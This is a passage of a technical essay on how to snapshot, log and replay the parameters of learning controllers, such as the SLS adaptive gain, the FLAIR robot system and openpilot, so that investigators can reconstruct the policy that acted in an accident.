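# Reconstructing decisions of controllers that keep learning during operation

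## Why the policy that acted may no longer exist

A controller is a program or device that reads sensors and issues commands to a machine or process. Many controllers run for years on fixed settings, but a learning controller changes some of its own settings while it runs, to cope with worn parts, a heavier load or weather that its designers did not foresee. This makes accidents harder to investigate. Suppose a tracked inspection robot swerves into a scaffold at ten, and its operator keeps driving it around the plant until a supervisor calls it in at eleven. An engineer who then copies the controller's memory gets the version that exists after another hour of driving. The version that swerved may be gone, even though nothing broke and nobody deleted anything.

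### What an update overwrites

A controller's parameters are the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into commands. In a neural network, engineers call them weights. The policy is the rule the controller follows at a given moment to turn inputs into commands, and the acting policy is the one in force when the controller made the decision under investigation. Two robots with the same software but different parameters follow different policies, so the software's version number does not identify the acting policy.

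A learning controller changes its parameters by an update rule, a formula that takes in new data. A common form is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t)g(t)

Here θ(t) is the list of all parameters at step t, and θ(t+1) is the list one step later. The controller computes g(t), a list of the same length, from its newest data. For each parameter, g(t) gives the direction in which the error grows and how steeply it grows. Because of the minus sign, the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate η(t) sets how far one update moves them, and it depends on t because some controllers vary it during operation.

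If a parameter is 2.0, the learning rate is 0.1 and g is 3, the updated value is 1.7, which normally overwrites the 2.0 in memory. Infinitely many combinations of old value, learning rate and g produce 1.7, so the old value cannot be recovered from the new one alone. Sensor recordings do not fully solve this, because the controller computed g from both the data and the old parameters. It is usually easier to start from an earlier saved copy of the parameters, called a snapshot, and work forwards.

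A controller also has an internal state, which is everything besides its parameters that it carries from one moment to the next, such as filter values or a network's memory. Two controllers with identical parameters can respond differently to the same sensor reading if their internal states differ.

How much of the policy that acted is lost, and how fast, depends on what changes in the controller. The controller may adjust one adaptive gain, update many weights continuously, receive whole new versions at intervals, or keep its weights fixed while its internal state adapts.

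### One adaptive gain: the Space Launch System

An adaptive gain is a multiplier that a controller applies to a control signal and adjusts while running. NASA's Space Launch System, the heavy rocket of the Artemis Moon programme, has one for each of its three axes of rotation. A baseline controller, which engineers fixed and tested before launch, calculates how far to swivel the engines, and the adaptive gain strengthens or weakens that response. At a gain of 1, the baseline controller flies the rocket as designed.

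Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, published the original law in 2012. They drew on the adaptive autopilot of the X-15 research aircraft, which had contributed to the loss of one X-15 in 1967. In slightly simplified notation, with K for the total gain and k for its adjustable part, the law is

K = k₀ + k

dk/dt = (1 − k/kₘₐₓ)·a·e² − α·k·y − β·(K − 1)

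The floor k₀ is 0.5 and kₘₐₓ is 1.5, so K stays between 0.5 and 2. The error e combines how far the rocket's angle and turning rate differ from those of a reference model, a simple calculation of how the rocket should respond. The squared error, multiplied by a = 500, raises the gain, and the bracket in front slows the rise as k nears its limit. The signal y measures fast oscillation in the engine command, a sign that the controller is shaking the structure or the fuel. This signal, multiplied by α = 50,000, lowers the gain. The last term, the leakage, moves K back towards 1 at a rate of β = 0.05 per second.

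In Orr and VanZwieten's simulations, the computer applied this law 50 times a second, so each value of the gain lasted a fiftieth of a second before the next replaced it. Each step applies the general update rule to a single parameter, with the time step as the learning rate. The leakage then removes the remaining trace of earlier values. With no further error or oscillation, a gain of 1.5 falls to about 1.02 within a minute.

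In one of their test cases, the simulated rocket's first bending frequency was 30% lower than modelled, and its bending registered twice as strongly at the sensor. Under the baseline controller alone, the rocket oscillated until it reached its structural load limit. In the run with the adaptive component, which became active ten seconds after liftoff, the gain immediately dropped close to 0.5 and the rocket stayed stable. The gain then drifted back towards 1. Someone who read only the final gain would not know that the controller had run at about half strength early in the flight.

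The rocket flew with a revised law. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a sum of the same three influences, which the computer clamps between two limits and then smooths with a second-order filter. Without the clamp, and with a simpler first-order filter, their law reduces to

(1/c)·dK/dt = A·yₑ − B·yₛ − (K − 1)

where yₑ and yₛ are the filtered error and oscillation signals, A and B are constants, and the filter's cutoff frequency c now sets the pace of the return to 1. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, again put the limits at 0.5 and 2. That is a factor of two either way, roughly the margin that launch engineers already require of a fixed controller.

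The team tested the software on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, over 95 rocket-like trajectories, before the first launch, Artemis I, in November 2022. The 2023 paper plots the gain on all three axes of that flight from liftoff to main engine cutoff. The gain stayed within 10% of 1 except on the yaw axis between 110 and 130 seconds, as the boosters burned out, when it was still within the range that simulations had predicted. The roll axis was more active than expected, probably because of friction in the engines' swivel bearings.

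Artemis II, on 1 April 2026, was the rocket's second successful launch (Via Satellite, 2026). In its initial assessment, NASA (2026) found that the rocket had placed the crew's spacecraft accurately, but did not mention the adaptive gain. The next flight is due in 2027, according to *'Full steam ahead'* (Dinner, 2026). These two flights are weak evidence about how the adaptive component would behave in an emergency, since it had little to do on the flight with the plotted gains. The record is still close to ideal, because three numbers per moment, together with baseline settings that engineers had fixed beforehand, are enough to identify the policy at any second of the ascent.

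### Many weights, updated continuously

A neural network can have thousands or millions of weights, and one update may change nearly all of them. In *Online Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Controllers for Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in advance, then let it keep learning while it drove. They did this in a simulated racing game and on a small real car that followed a line using an event camera, which registers changes in brightness.

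Each update to such a controller overwrites the old weights, as happens with the rocket's gain, but there are far too many weights to send routinely over a telemetry channel. A network with a million weights at four bytes each, updated 50 times a second, would produce 200 megabytes of parameters every second. The plain update rule also has nothing like the leakage term, so the weights have no known resting value to return to. After an hour they may be close to the weights of the policy that acted or far from them, and an investigator cannot tell which from the final weights alone.

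### Whole versions at intervals: FLAIR

A fleet operator might collect data all day, train a new controller on it and install the result overnight. The policy that acted in an accident then remains available until an installer overwrites its file, perhaps weeks later. Archiving every release prevents this loss.

FLAIR (Fast Learning-based Adaptation for Immediate Recovery), a recent system from Imperial College London, replaces its learned model in much the same way, several times a second. Allard, Flageat and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Getting robots back on track by reconstituting control in unexpected situations*. FLAIR sits between a human operator and a robot's existing controller. The operator requests a forward speed and a turning speed. Without FLAIR, a robot whose right track has lost power would curve to the right when told to go straight, and the operator would have to correct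 for it. FLAIR learns a model of what the robot currently does with each command, checks 10,201 candidate commands against that model, and sends the one whose predicted result is closest to the request.

The model has two layers. A cubic polynomial captures a disturbance that affects all commands alike, such as a weak track. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from the nearest stored examples, then corrects errors specific to individual commands. FLAIR fits both to at most 1,000 stored points, each of which pairs a command with the motion that followed. It sorts the points into a grid by command, so that a long stretch of driving straight does not displace data from rarer turns. A new point replaces the oldest in its cell, and FLAIR also drops the oldest points overall to stay within the 1,000-point limit.

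FLAIR trains a new model from these points in under 225 milliseconds. At that rate, an hour of driving would produce about 16,000 models. Unlike the update rule above, where θ(t+1) depends on θ(t), FLAIR fits each model without using the previous one. An investigator could therefore, in principle, refit the model for a given moment using only the points stored at that moment, about 5,000 numbers, and the few settings that FLAIR freezes after its first seconds of operation. The investigator would still need to know which model was in use, because FLAIR collects data, trains and selects commands in parallel.

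FLAIR continually compares the motion its model predicts with the motion the sensors measure. When the two differ by more than a set threshold, it deletes all its data points and starts again. This is sensible, because data from before a change would mislead the new model. But a collision that damages a track could trigger such a reset, so an accident may erase the data behind the policy that led to it.

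The trials show how often this can happen. Allard and colleagues ran a tracked robot round three circuits, divided into five separately scored sections. Most disturbances came from slowing one track in software, either constantly, in alternation, or depending on the robot's heading, as a side wind would. The others were a slippery ramp and obstacles that shook the sensors. An automatic driver replaced the operator to rule out fatigue and differences in skill. Each method was repeated 20 times on each circuit, for a total of 740 runs and about 19 hours. On the section with alternating disturbances, FLAIR had to learn a new model for each of four changes in a single run.

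Ntumba wrote in Imperial's announcement, *New AI method helps human operators regain control of vehicles*, that vehicles recovered "up to 74 per cent of normal operability". The 74% is in fact the median of the five sections, which ranged from 54.9% to 101.0%, and it measures the share of the extra steering error that FLAIR removed. In the wind section, for instance, the error was 40.8% higher than in undisturbed driving without FLAIR and 10.3% higher with it. Two conventional methods left about twice as much extra error as FLAIR across the sections. A reinforcement-learning controller that learned during the runs behaved so unsafely that the team stopped it before it completed a circuit. These are good results for a small tracked robot under mostly simulated faults, but the tests used an automatic driver, so how much a human operator would gain is still unknown.

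### Fixed weights, adapting state

With L1 adaptive control, one of the conventional methods in those trials, a policy can disappear even though every parameter stays fixed. The supplement to the FLAIR paper, *Getting Robots Back On Track by Reconstituting Control in Unexpected Situations*, gives the controller's equations. The team tuned the controller's constants beforehand and did not change them afterwards. At every time step, the controller compared the predicted motion with the measured motion, revised its estimate of the disturbance, and used that estimate to correct the next command.

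The commands depended on the disturbance estimate as well as the constants, and each step replaced the previous estimate. An engineer who copied the constants after a run would therefore be missing part of the policy that acted, even though the constants had not changed. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next, pose the same problem even when nobody is training them. In either case, switching the machine off may clear the remaining state.

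Real systems can combine these kinds of change. Lemmel and colleagues' network is recurrent, so both its weights and its memory change. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* describes a robot whose original learned controller stays fixed, with a small corrective controller that becomes active only when performance drops. An investigator could easily obtain the large fixed controller, but the part at work when something goes wrong is the small corrective one, which changes.

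### Three questions about one command

After an accident such as the robot's swerve, investigators can ask:

- What did the controller command?
- Which policy produced that command?
- How did that policy come to be?

A command log records what the controller ordered, such as a sharp left turn at three seconds past ten. It does not show whether the robot would also have turned if the scaffold had been a metre further away, or whether the plant's other robots would do the same tomorrow. To find that out, an engineer needs the policy that issued the command in order to run it on altered inputs.

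Logged commands alone rarely identify the policy that issued them. A rocket engine angle of 3 degrees could come from a baseline output of 3 degrees and a gain of 1, or from an output of 2 degrees and a gain of 1.5. If the log also holds the baseline output, dividing the command by it gives the gain. But one logged command can't determine the weights of a network with a million of them, because it supplies only a few equations.

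The policy was shaped by its training data, its learning rates and the events that started or stopped the learning. This history matters for blame and repair. For example, an hour on a wet floor may have taught the robot to turn too hard. A snapshot from the right moment preserves the policy but may contain nothing about its origins. A maintenance diary can show in general terms what a controller learned from, but still be far too coarse to rebuild its weights.

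From here on, the main concern is identifying the policy that produced the command. The policy's history matters mostly because an investigator with a sufficiently complete record of its updates can recompute the parameters it had at the moment of the accident.

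## What a snapshot must contain and how often to take one

An engineer can rerun the acting policy from a snapshot only if the snapshot holds everything that influenced the command. The weights usually take up the most space, but several smaller items can change the result just as much.

### What fixes a decision

The snapshot should hold the weights in the number format the controller used when it acted, because many learning systems keep two sets in different formats. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes the standard arrangement for large language models, in which the learning process adjusts 32-bit weights and the network computes its outputs with copies rounded to 16 bits. In a controller built this way, the 16-bit copies determine the command, and the 32-bit originals matter only for later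 learning.

Next comes the internal state. Suppose the robot's steering controller has three weights (0.8, 0.2 and 10) and one memory value h. At each step it reads a sensor value x and computes

h(new) = 0.8·h + 0.2·x

command = 10·h(new)

Just before the swerve, h was 1.5 and the sensor read 1, so the new memory value was 1.4 and the controller commanded a turn of 14 degrees. Suppose an engineer restores the same three weights but leaves the memory at zero, as in a freshly started program. The same sensor reading then gives a memory value of 0.2 and a turn of 2 degrees, which does not reproduce the swerve.

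Recorded sensor readings can repair this particular omission. If the engineer starts the rerun 20 steps earlier, an initial error of 12 degrees shrinks to about 0.14 degrees by the moment of the swerve, because each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. But if the first weight were 1, the memory would add up readings without discounting old ones, and the error would never shrink. Some controllers have a memory of fixed length, which is easier to restore. *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describes a new driving policy for openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system made by the company comma. The policy uses the last two seconds of input at five frames a second, so ten recorded frames are enough to refill its memory.

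Most neural controllers also normalise their inputs, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, and some keep adjusting these two numbers while they run. A distance of 3 metres enters the network as 2 if the average is 2 metres and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, but as 0.5 if the average is 2.5 metres and the standard deviation is 1 metre. Programs often keep these numbers in a separate file from the weights, so they are easy to leave out of a snapshot.

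Some controllers choose their commands partly at random, especially those that learn by trial and error. A computer normally produces random numbers with a formula, and the next number depends on a stored state. If the snapshot includes that state, an engineer can repeat the same draws. Logging the random number next to each command is often simpler. Without either record, an investigator can work out how likely a given command was under the policy, but cannot reproduce the choice.

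The snapshot should include the software version because the same weights may behave differently, or not run at all, in another program. In *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023) modernised the software of a racing drone and found that networks from the older training software crashed the new flight firmware. A change in how the program uses a learned value is harder to spot than a crash. Comma's *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) introduced a program that learns how long a car takes to respond to a steering command. At first it ran in "shadow mode", in which openpilot computed the delay but didn't use it to steer. Openpilot began to steer by the learned value in *openpilot 0.10*, later that year. An investigator who finds a learned delay in a log therefore needs the version number to tell whether it affected the car.

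A safety filter may then alter the policy's command. If the robot's filter limits turns to 10 degrees, the policy's 14 becomes 10, and an investigator who sees only the 10 may look for a fault in the wrong place. A controller should log the command before and after the filter. The snapshot should also include the filter's settings and any memory it keeps, such as the previous command in a filter that limits how fast commands may change. Filters change between releases too, and sometimes differ between machines on the same release. In openpilot 0.9.9, comma redesigned the steering limits for Tesla cars and planned to move other makes to the new scheme later.

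### What learning needs in order to continue

An engineer can repeat a single decision with these items, but needs additional ones to resume learning from a snapshot or to recompute the parameters at a moment between two snapshots.

The largest addition is usually the state of the optimiser, the part of the learning program that turns g into a change of the weights. The plain update rule needs no memory, but the widely used optimiser Adam keeps a running average of g and of its square for every weight. A full copy is then three times the size of the weights alone (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems*). If the averages are missing, the first update after a restart will differ from the original one even with identical data. Most methods for compressing snapshots, which engineers who train neural networks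 call checkpoints, cover only the weights (Kim and Belyaev, 2025, *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints*).

Many learners also reuse stored experience, a collection of past inputs, commands and results. This can take up far more space than a small network. The drone of El Mabsout and colleagues produced observations of 59 bytes each, so a million of them would take up 59 MB, while 10,000 four-byte weights take up 40 kB. It makes sense to write the experience once, to a continuous log, and to store in each snapshot only which entries the learner held and how far it had read. If the learner picks entries at random, the snapshot also needs its random-number state. FLAIR is an exception because it refits its model from the stored points, so they are needed to repeat even a single decision.

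*Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that saved the reading position in this way for Facebook's recommendation models. Separate computers read the data ahead of time and held some of it in queues, so a snapshot could record data as read before the model had learned from it. The system prevented this by setting exactly how much data those computers delivered before the next snapshot, so that the queues were empty when it was taken. A robot has the same problem if its sensor program runs ahead of its learning program.

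The last item is the schedule position, usually a count of the updates so far. It takes only a few bytes. But if the learning rate falls as the count rises, a learner that restarts the count from zero will take much larger steps than the original did.

### The storage arithmetic

Ten thousand four-byte weights take up 40 kB. If the controller saves them 100 times a second, it writes 4 MB a second, or 115.2 GB in an eight-hour shift, and fills a 128 GB memory card in about nine hours. If it saves them every ten seconds, it writes 2,880 copies in a shift, or 115.2 MB, and the card lasts for about 1,100 shifts. Saving Adam's two extra values per weight as well triples the storage needed at either rate.

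A billion 16-bit weights take up 2 GB per copy. If the learner keeps 32-bit weights and two 32-bit averages for each of them, its state takes up 12 GB, six times as much as the 16-bit weights the controller acts with. In that case, the snapshot can leave out the 16-bit weights, because rounding the 32-bit ones reproduces them.

| Contents of each copy | Size of one copy | Eight hours at 100 copies a second | Eight hours at one copy every ten seconds |
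|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 four-byte weights | 40 kB | 115.2 GB | 115.2 MB |
| The same weights with Adam's averages | 120 kB | 345.6 GB | 345.6 MB |
| A billion two-byte weights | 2 GB | 5.76 PB | 5.76 TB |
| A billion 32-bit weights with Adam's averages | 12 GB | 34.56 PB | 34.56 TB |

These figures leave out the internal state and the other small items, which rarely add much to the total. Stored experience can add a great deal, which is another reason to write each piece of it only once.

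The interval between snapshots also determines how much uncertainty remains. A controller that updates 50 times a second makes 500 updates between snapshots taken ten seconds apart. If those updates were logged, an investigator can recompute the policy at any point between the two snapshots. Otherwise, the investigator has only the policies from shortly before and shortly after the accident. If both swerve when given the recorded inputs, the acting policy very probably swerved for the same reason. If only one does, the reason for the swerve remains uncertain, and a shorter interval would have justified the extra storage.

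### When to take a snapshot

Taking snapshots at fixed intervals is the simplest choice, and it makes gaps easy to notice because an investigator knows how many snapshots there should be. But controllers learn at uneven rates, so a fixed interval can be too long to capture fast changes. In Orr and VanZwieten's simulation, the rocket's gain dropped to about half almost at once and then recovered slowly. Snapshots every ten seconds would have captured little detail of the drop, though enough of the recovery.

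A controller can instead save a copy whenever its parameters have changed by more than a set amount. It should measure the change from the last saved copy, because a slow drift may never trigger a snapshot if the controller compares only successive updates. For a single gain, a threshold is easy to choose, because a change of 0.05 has a known effect on the command. For a network, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how much their commands differ. A better test is to run the current and saved policies on, say, 100 recorded situations and compare their commands. This takes computing time, and the 100 situations may not include one that resembles the accident.

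Events such as an impact, an emergency stop, an operator taking over, or an intervention by the safety filter can also trigger snapshots. A designer should add to these triggers any event that makes the controller discard what it has learned. FLAIR, for instance, would have to save its data points before it deletes them.

A snapshot triggered by an event such as a collision comes after the decision it is meant to record. If an impact sensor takes 0.2 seconds to respond and the controller updates 50 times a second, ten updates will have overwritten the policy in use at impact by the time the copy begins. Yao and colleagues mention just-in-time checkpointing, a data-centre method that makes a copy only after the system detects a failure. It relies on other computers that still hold the same state. A lone robot has no such duplicate, and the collision may cut its power before the copy is complete.

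Events alone are therefore not enough, but they work well with an overwriting buffer. The controller saves copies at a high rate into a fixed amount of memory, and each new copy replaces the oldest. For the small network, a minute of copies at 100 a second takes up 240 MB. When an event occurs, the controller locks the buffer so that nothing can overwrite it, and continues saving copies in a second one.

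A buffer helps only if its trigger fires before the relevant data is overwritten. If the robot's swerve was too gentle to set off the impact sensor, a one-minute buffer would have overwritten the policy that controlled the swerve by a minute past ten, long before the supervisor called the robot in at eleven. Permanent copies saved every ten seconds would still exist. For a controller of this size, the buffer and the permanent copies together need little storage.

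### Smaller copies

Large controllers cannot afford full copies at such rates, so engineers save only what has changed. Check-N-Run was an early large-scale example. Facebook's recommendation models took up terabytes, mostly in tables of which each update touched only a few rows. About 26% of one large model changed in any half hour. Eisenman and colleagues compared three schemes:

- Each copy holds all changes since one full copy. A restore needs two files, but the copies keep growing.
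- Each copy holds only the changes since the previous copy. The files are smaller, but a restore needs all of them.
- Each copy holds all changes since the last full copy, and the system makes a new full copy when this is likely to save space.

For the third scheme, they measured each copy as a fraction of a full one. After i partial copies of sizes S₁ to Sᵢ, the system makes a full copy if

1 + S₁ + … + Sᵢ ≤ (i + 1)·Sᵢ

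The left side estimates the total size of the next i + 1 copies if the first is a full copy, assuming that changes build up as they did before. The right side is their smallest possible total size if all are partial, since each partial copy is at least as large as the one before. For example, if the partial copies so far have sizes of 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.58, the left side is 2.73 and the right side is 2.9, so the next copy should be full.

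Regular full copies also help an investigator because, in the second scheme, one damaged file makes every later state up to the next full copy unrecoverable.

Check-N-Run reduced the amount of data written by a factor of 6 to 17, but much of this came from quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. Saving only the changes cut the average amount written by somewhat more than half. Facebook could accept quantisation because the models' average accuracy hardly suffered after a restart. Quantisation is a bad choice for evidence, because the restored policy is only approximately the one that acted, and an investigation may depend on one borderline decision.

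In most other networks, every update changes nearly all the weights, so storing only the changed ones saves little space. Yao and colleagues therefore save the gradient g, which is a third of the size of the full change when the optimiser is Adam. This is already close to an update log, since a restore has to run the optimiser again. Their system, LowDiff, can save after every update. A variant, LowDiff+, continually merges the changes into one current copy. This suits restarting after a breakdown, but it overwrites the history that an investigator would want.

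Other recent methods compress the difference between successive copies without losing any information. Many compare the copies bit by bit, which limits compression because two neighbouring 16-bit numbers can differ in 11 bits. Ashok (2026), in *ULPack*, counts how many representable numbers lie between the old value and the new one. The compression program uses the size of the old weight to help predict this count. Ashok reconstructed every copy exactly. For language models in their main training phase, the copies shrank to between 47% and 79% of their original size. In a later phase of reinforcement learning, in which the weights change much less, they shrank to 4.5%, though this result comes from only three pairs of copies. Ashok did not test the method on optimiser states.

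Copies taken closer together compress better, but taking them more often still increases total storage. For the language model BLOOM, Ashok found that halving the interval between copies reduced the average compressed copy from 57.05% to 52.67% of full size. Because this doubles the number of copies, they take up about 85% more space in total.

Rounding can make the savings far larger. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed exactly the same from one update to the next during reinforcement learning. A 16-bit weight of 0.5 changes only when the 32-bit original has moved by roughly 0.002. At their learning rate, a typical update moves the original by about 0.000003, so changing the 16-bit weight can take hundreds of updates in the same direction. Their system, PULSESync, sends only the positions and new values of the weights that have changed. For a model of seven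 billion weights, this reduced each transfer from 14 GB to about 108 MB, and every transfer passed a check for exact reconstruction. Because PULSESync sends new values rather than differences, rounding errors cannot build up along the chain. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) and *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describe similar systems.

These systems are designed to send current weights to many computers, but an engineer could also archive the messages as a record of every acting policy. The archive would lack the 32-bit weights and the optimiser state, so nobody could use it to resume learning exactly.

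All of these results come from language and recommendation models. A controller that has to compensate for a failing track within seconds changes its weights in much larger steps, and small controllers often act directly with 32-bit weights. Both make compression less effective. Ashok's two 32-bit models shrank only to 71% and 79% of their original size. Compression at that ratio would save only about 10 kB on a 40 kB copy, which is hardly worth the added complexity, so small controllers should save full copies.

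### Protected and off-board copies

An accident can destroy the stored snapshots along with the machine. Aircraft flight recorders keep their memory in a case built to survive impact, fire and water, and a learning controller could write its snapshots to a similar unit. Such memory is likely to be smaller and slower than ordinary storage. A 40 kB network fits easily, even with a minute of history. For a 2 GB network, the designer might have to store only the latest full copy and the changes since then. The unit also needs a small reserve of power to finish the last write after the main supply fails.

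The machine can instead send copies elsewhere. Sending one every ten seconds takes 32 kilobits a second for the small network, which a modest radio link can carry, and 1.6 gigabits a second for the large one. The same accident may cut off radio contact, so the machine should keep its own copies too.

Some systems already have an off-board copy. The microcontroller on El Mabsout and colleagues' drone could run a neural network but was too weak to train one, so their firmware, SwaNNFlight, sent observations to a ground station 244 times a second. The ground station trained the network and sent new versions back during the flight. The observations came to about 14 kB a second, or 52 MB an hour. A new network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons took about 11 seconds to arrive, while the drone kept flying with the old one. Switching to the new network took another 134 milliseconds.

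A ground station like this can archive every version it sends and nearly all the data behind it. In the team's tests, with the drone on a light tether, a network that had adapted mostly to gentle manoeuvres often lost control when asked for faster turns. An archive of every version would have let someone find the update at which this began.

The drone itself has to record when it switches to a new network, because the ground station's clock is not enough to tell which version was flying. A network sent at 12:00:00 could not have acted until about 12:00:11, or later if the link was poor.

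### Time stamps, hashes and unfinished copies

A time stamp should therefore record when a set of parameters began to control the machine. The times of the newest data and of the update are also useful, but they don't show when the parameters took control. Giving each set a serial number and logging that number with every command also helps, since two events can have the same time stamp.

Ordinary clocks can jump when a network or satellite signal corrects them, so a later event may appear to come first. Computers also have a monotonic clock, which only runs forwards but usually starts from zero when the machine starts. openpilot attaches monotonic times to its internal messages. A careful record contains both kinds of time, so that an investigator can put events in order and match them to security footage and witness accounts.

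SwaNNFlight attached a short number, called a cyclic redundancy check, to each packet, and the drone recomputed it on arrival to detect damage. Such a check catches accidental errors, but anyone who deliberately alters a file can easily make it match. That is much harder with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

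A hash protects the snapshot only if the person who might alter the file cannot also replace the hash. The controller should therefore send the hash to someone else immediately. This is feasible even when the weights are far too large to send, because 100 hashes a second take only 3.2 kB/s. The program should compute the hash from the weights in working memory, since the file on disk may already differ from them. The hash should also cover the rest of the snapshot.

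A copy can also go wrong if the controller keeps learning while writing it. Writing 2 GB at 200 MB a second takes ten seconds, and the controller may make 500 updates in that time. The first weights in the file would then be older than the last ones, and together they would form a policy that the controller never used. Check-N-Run avoided this by pausing learning while it copied the weights to another part of memory, then writing them to storage in the background. With 128 processors, the pause lasted less than seven seconds. Facebook's default was one copy every half hour, so learning was paused less than 0.4% of the time.

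A controller in operation cannot stop steering for seven seconds, but it can stop updating its weights for that long and keep steering. Its internal state still changes with every command, so the program has to copy that state between two control steps, which is usually possible because the state is small.

Power may fail halfway through a write. The usual protection is to write the snapshot under a temporary name, check its hash and only then give the file its final name. In Check-N-Run, a snapshot became valid only when every computer had stored its part, and the system could delete an older one only after that. Investigators should still keep an unfinished file, because it may hold the newest surviving weights for part of the network, even though it cannot replace a complete snapshot.

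### What openpilot records

openpilot learns several steering values during a drive, and comma has published enough of its code and documentation to check what becomes of them. Cars of the same model respond differently to the same steering force, depending on tyre wear and air pressure among other things. Since *openpilot 0.9.0*, a program has learned two values for this relationship live in each individual car, and saved them at the end of a route for use on the next.

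A second program, in comma's *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, estimates the steering ratio, tyre stiffness and the error of the steering-angle sensor. It sends its estimates to the rest of openpilot about 20 times a second and saves them once a minute, replacing the previous saved values.

openpilot does log its learned steering parameters. According to comma's *Logging* page, the full logs contain every message between openpilot's processes, in one-minute files. Smaller logs, meant for quick upload and permanent storage, hold only a thinned selection of the messages. *openpilot Documentation* states that openpilot uploads driving data to comma's servers by default, though users can switch this off. Users can also protect a limited number of routes from deletion. After an accident, it would be wise to protect the route at once and to secure the full log from the device.

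The full log shows which steering values openpilot had estimated at a given moment, but it does not normally record the learner's complete state. The second program also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, which determines how strongly new data will move it. Outside debugging mode, its messages include only some of these uncertainties, so an engineer could not resume the learning exactly from one of them.

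The saved values are a poor substitute for the log. At the start of each drive, the program resets the tyre stiffness to its default, because a value learned on a wet road may be too low for the next trip. About a minute later, it saves the new value over the old one. If someone restarts the car after an accident in the rain and leaves it running, the program can therefore overwrite the stiffness saved during the drive in which the accident happened.

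## Logging learning rates and updates between snapshots

For most networks, saving the parameters after every update takes too much space. An update log instead records what went into each update, which usually takes less space. Replay reruns the logged updates from a snapshot to recompute the parameters at a later moment.

Replay works because the old state of a model and the gradient g together determine the new state. *Checkmate* (2025) describes a backup system for data centres that relies on this. An investigator who repeats the calculation with the same numbers gets the same parameters, apart from small differences that rounding and the order of additions can cause.

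### A replay worked in full

Suppose the inspection robot has a single learned parameter θ, and its command is θ times its input. It learns by the rule

θ ← θ − η·e·φ

Here e is the error, φ is the input the robot learned from, and e·φ is the gradient. The learning rate η is 0.1. The last snapshot before the swerve holds θ = 0.500, and the log contains four later updates.

| Update | e | φ | Change in θ | θ afterwards |
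|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.020 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.100 | 0.380 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 1 | +0.010 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.060 | 0.330 |

At the moment of the swerve, the input was 10, so the robot commanded 3.30. An investigator who ran the old snapshot on that input would get 5.00. If the log contained the wrong learning rate, 0.05, the replay would end at θ = 0.415 and a command of 4.15, which looks as plausible as the correct 3.30.

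The replay also has to stop at the last update that took effect before the command. If the robot issued its command before the fourth update took effect, the acting parameter was 0.390 and the command was 3.90. As with snapshots, the log therefore has to show when each update took effect.

The procedure is the same for a network with many weights:

1. Load the last snapshot from before the decision, including the optimiser's state.
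2. Find the first logged update that came after the snapshot.
3. Apply the updates in their original order, each with its own learning rate.
4. Stop after the last update that took effect before the command.
5. Restore the internal state and run the policy on the recorded inputs.

A log can hold the errors themselves or the measurements from which the controller computed them. If each error e is the predicted value θφ minus a measured value y, the four measurements were 0.3, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.185. A replay from measurements has to recompute every error with the current θ, so one mistake affects all later errors. With the wrong rate of 0.05, the replay ends at a command of 4.04 instead of 4.15. With the right rate but the updates in reverse order, it ends at 3.41. The order would not matter in this simple case if the replay used the logged errors, because the four changes just add up.

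Logging both the error and the measurement adds four bytes per update and lets the investigator check the learning rate. At the wrong rate, the recomputed second error is 0.52 while the logged one is 0.5, so the investigator can notice the mistake after a single update.

### What each entry must contain

The system in *SCOUT* (2026) repeats individual optimiser updates to find faulty hardware. To repeat an update, it copies the parameters from before the update, the effective gradient, the optimiser's state and the update's settings. When replaying a controller's updates from a snapshot, the snapshot supplies the parameters and optimiser state for the first update, and each update produces them for the next. The log therefore has to supply the effective gradient and settings for every update.

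| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The values that entered the learner, after any filtering and normalisation |
| Error or reward | The number that the update used, and where it came from |
| Effective learning rate | The rate after schedules, clipping and automatic adjustment |
| Batch order | Which stored examples the update used, and in what order |
| Random draws | The numbers themselves, or enough to regenerate them |
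| Resets | When the controller cleared or restored something, and what it was |
| Skipped or rejected updates | An entry for each one, with the reason |

The learning rate a controller applies often differs from the one in its configuration file. A schedule may have lowered the rate, and many learners clip the gradient, shrinking it when it exceeds a set size. If the robot had clipped its gradients at 0.8, the second update would have changed θ by 0.08 instead of 0.1, and the final command would have been 3.50. When clipping shrinks the whole gradient by one factor, the log can hold a single effective rate, the scheduled rate times that factor. When clipping limits each element separately, no single rate describes the result, so the replay has to apply the same limits.

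Some flight-control learners work out a new rate at every step. TensorAeroSpace's *Online-adaptive agents* documents five of them in a software library for aircraft control. They predict a command, carry it out and learn from the result in every control cycle, using recursive least squares to fit a small model of the aircraft. For one parameter, the standard form of this method is

K = Pφ / (λ + φ²P)

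θ ← θ + K(y − θφ)

P ← (1 − Kφ)P / λ

K takes the place of the learning rate, and P measures the remaining uncertainty in the estimate of θ. The forgetting factor λ sets how quickly old measurements lose influence. TensorAeroSpace suggests 0.995 for simulations without noise and 0.9999 for noisy real data. At 100 updates a second, a measurement loses half its weight after about 1.4 seconds with λ = 0.995 and after about 69 seconds with λ = 0.9999.

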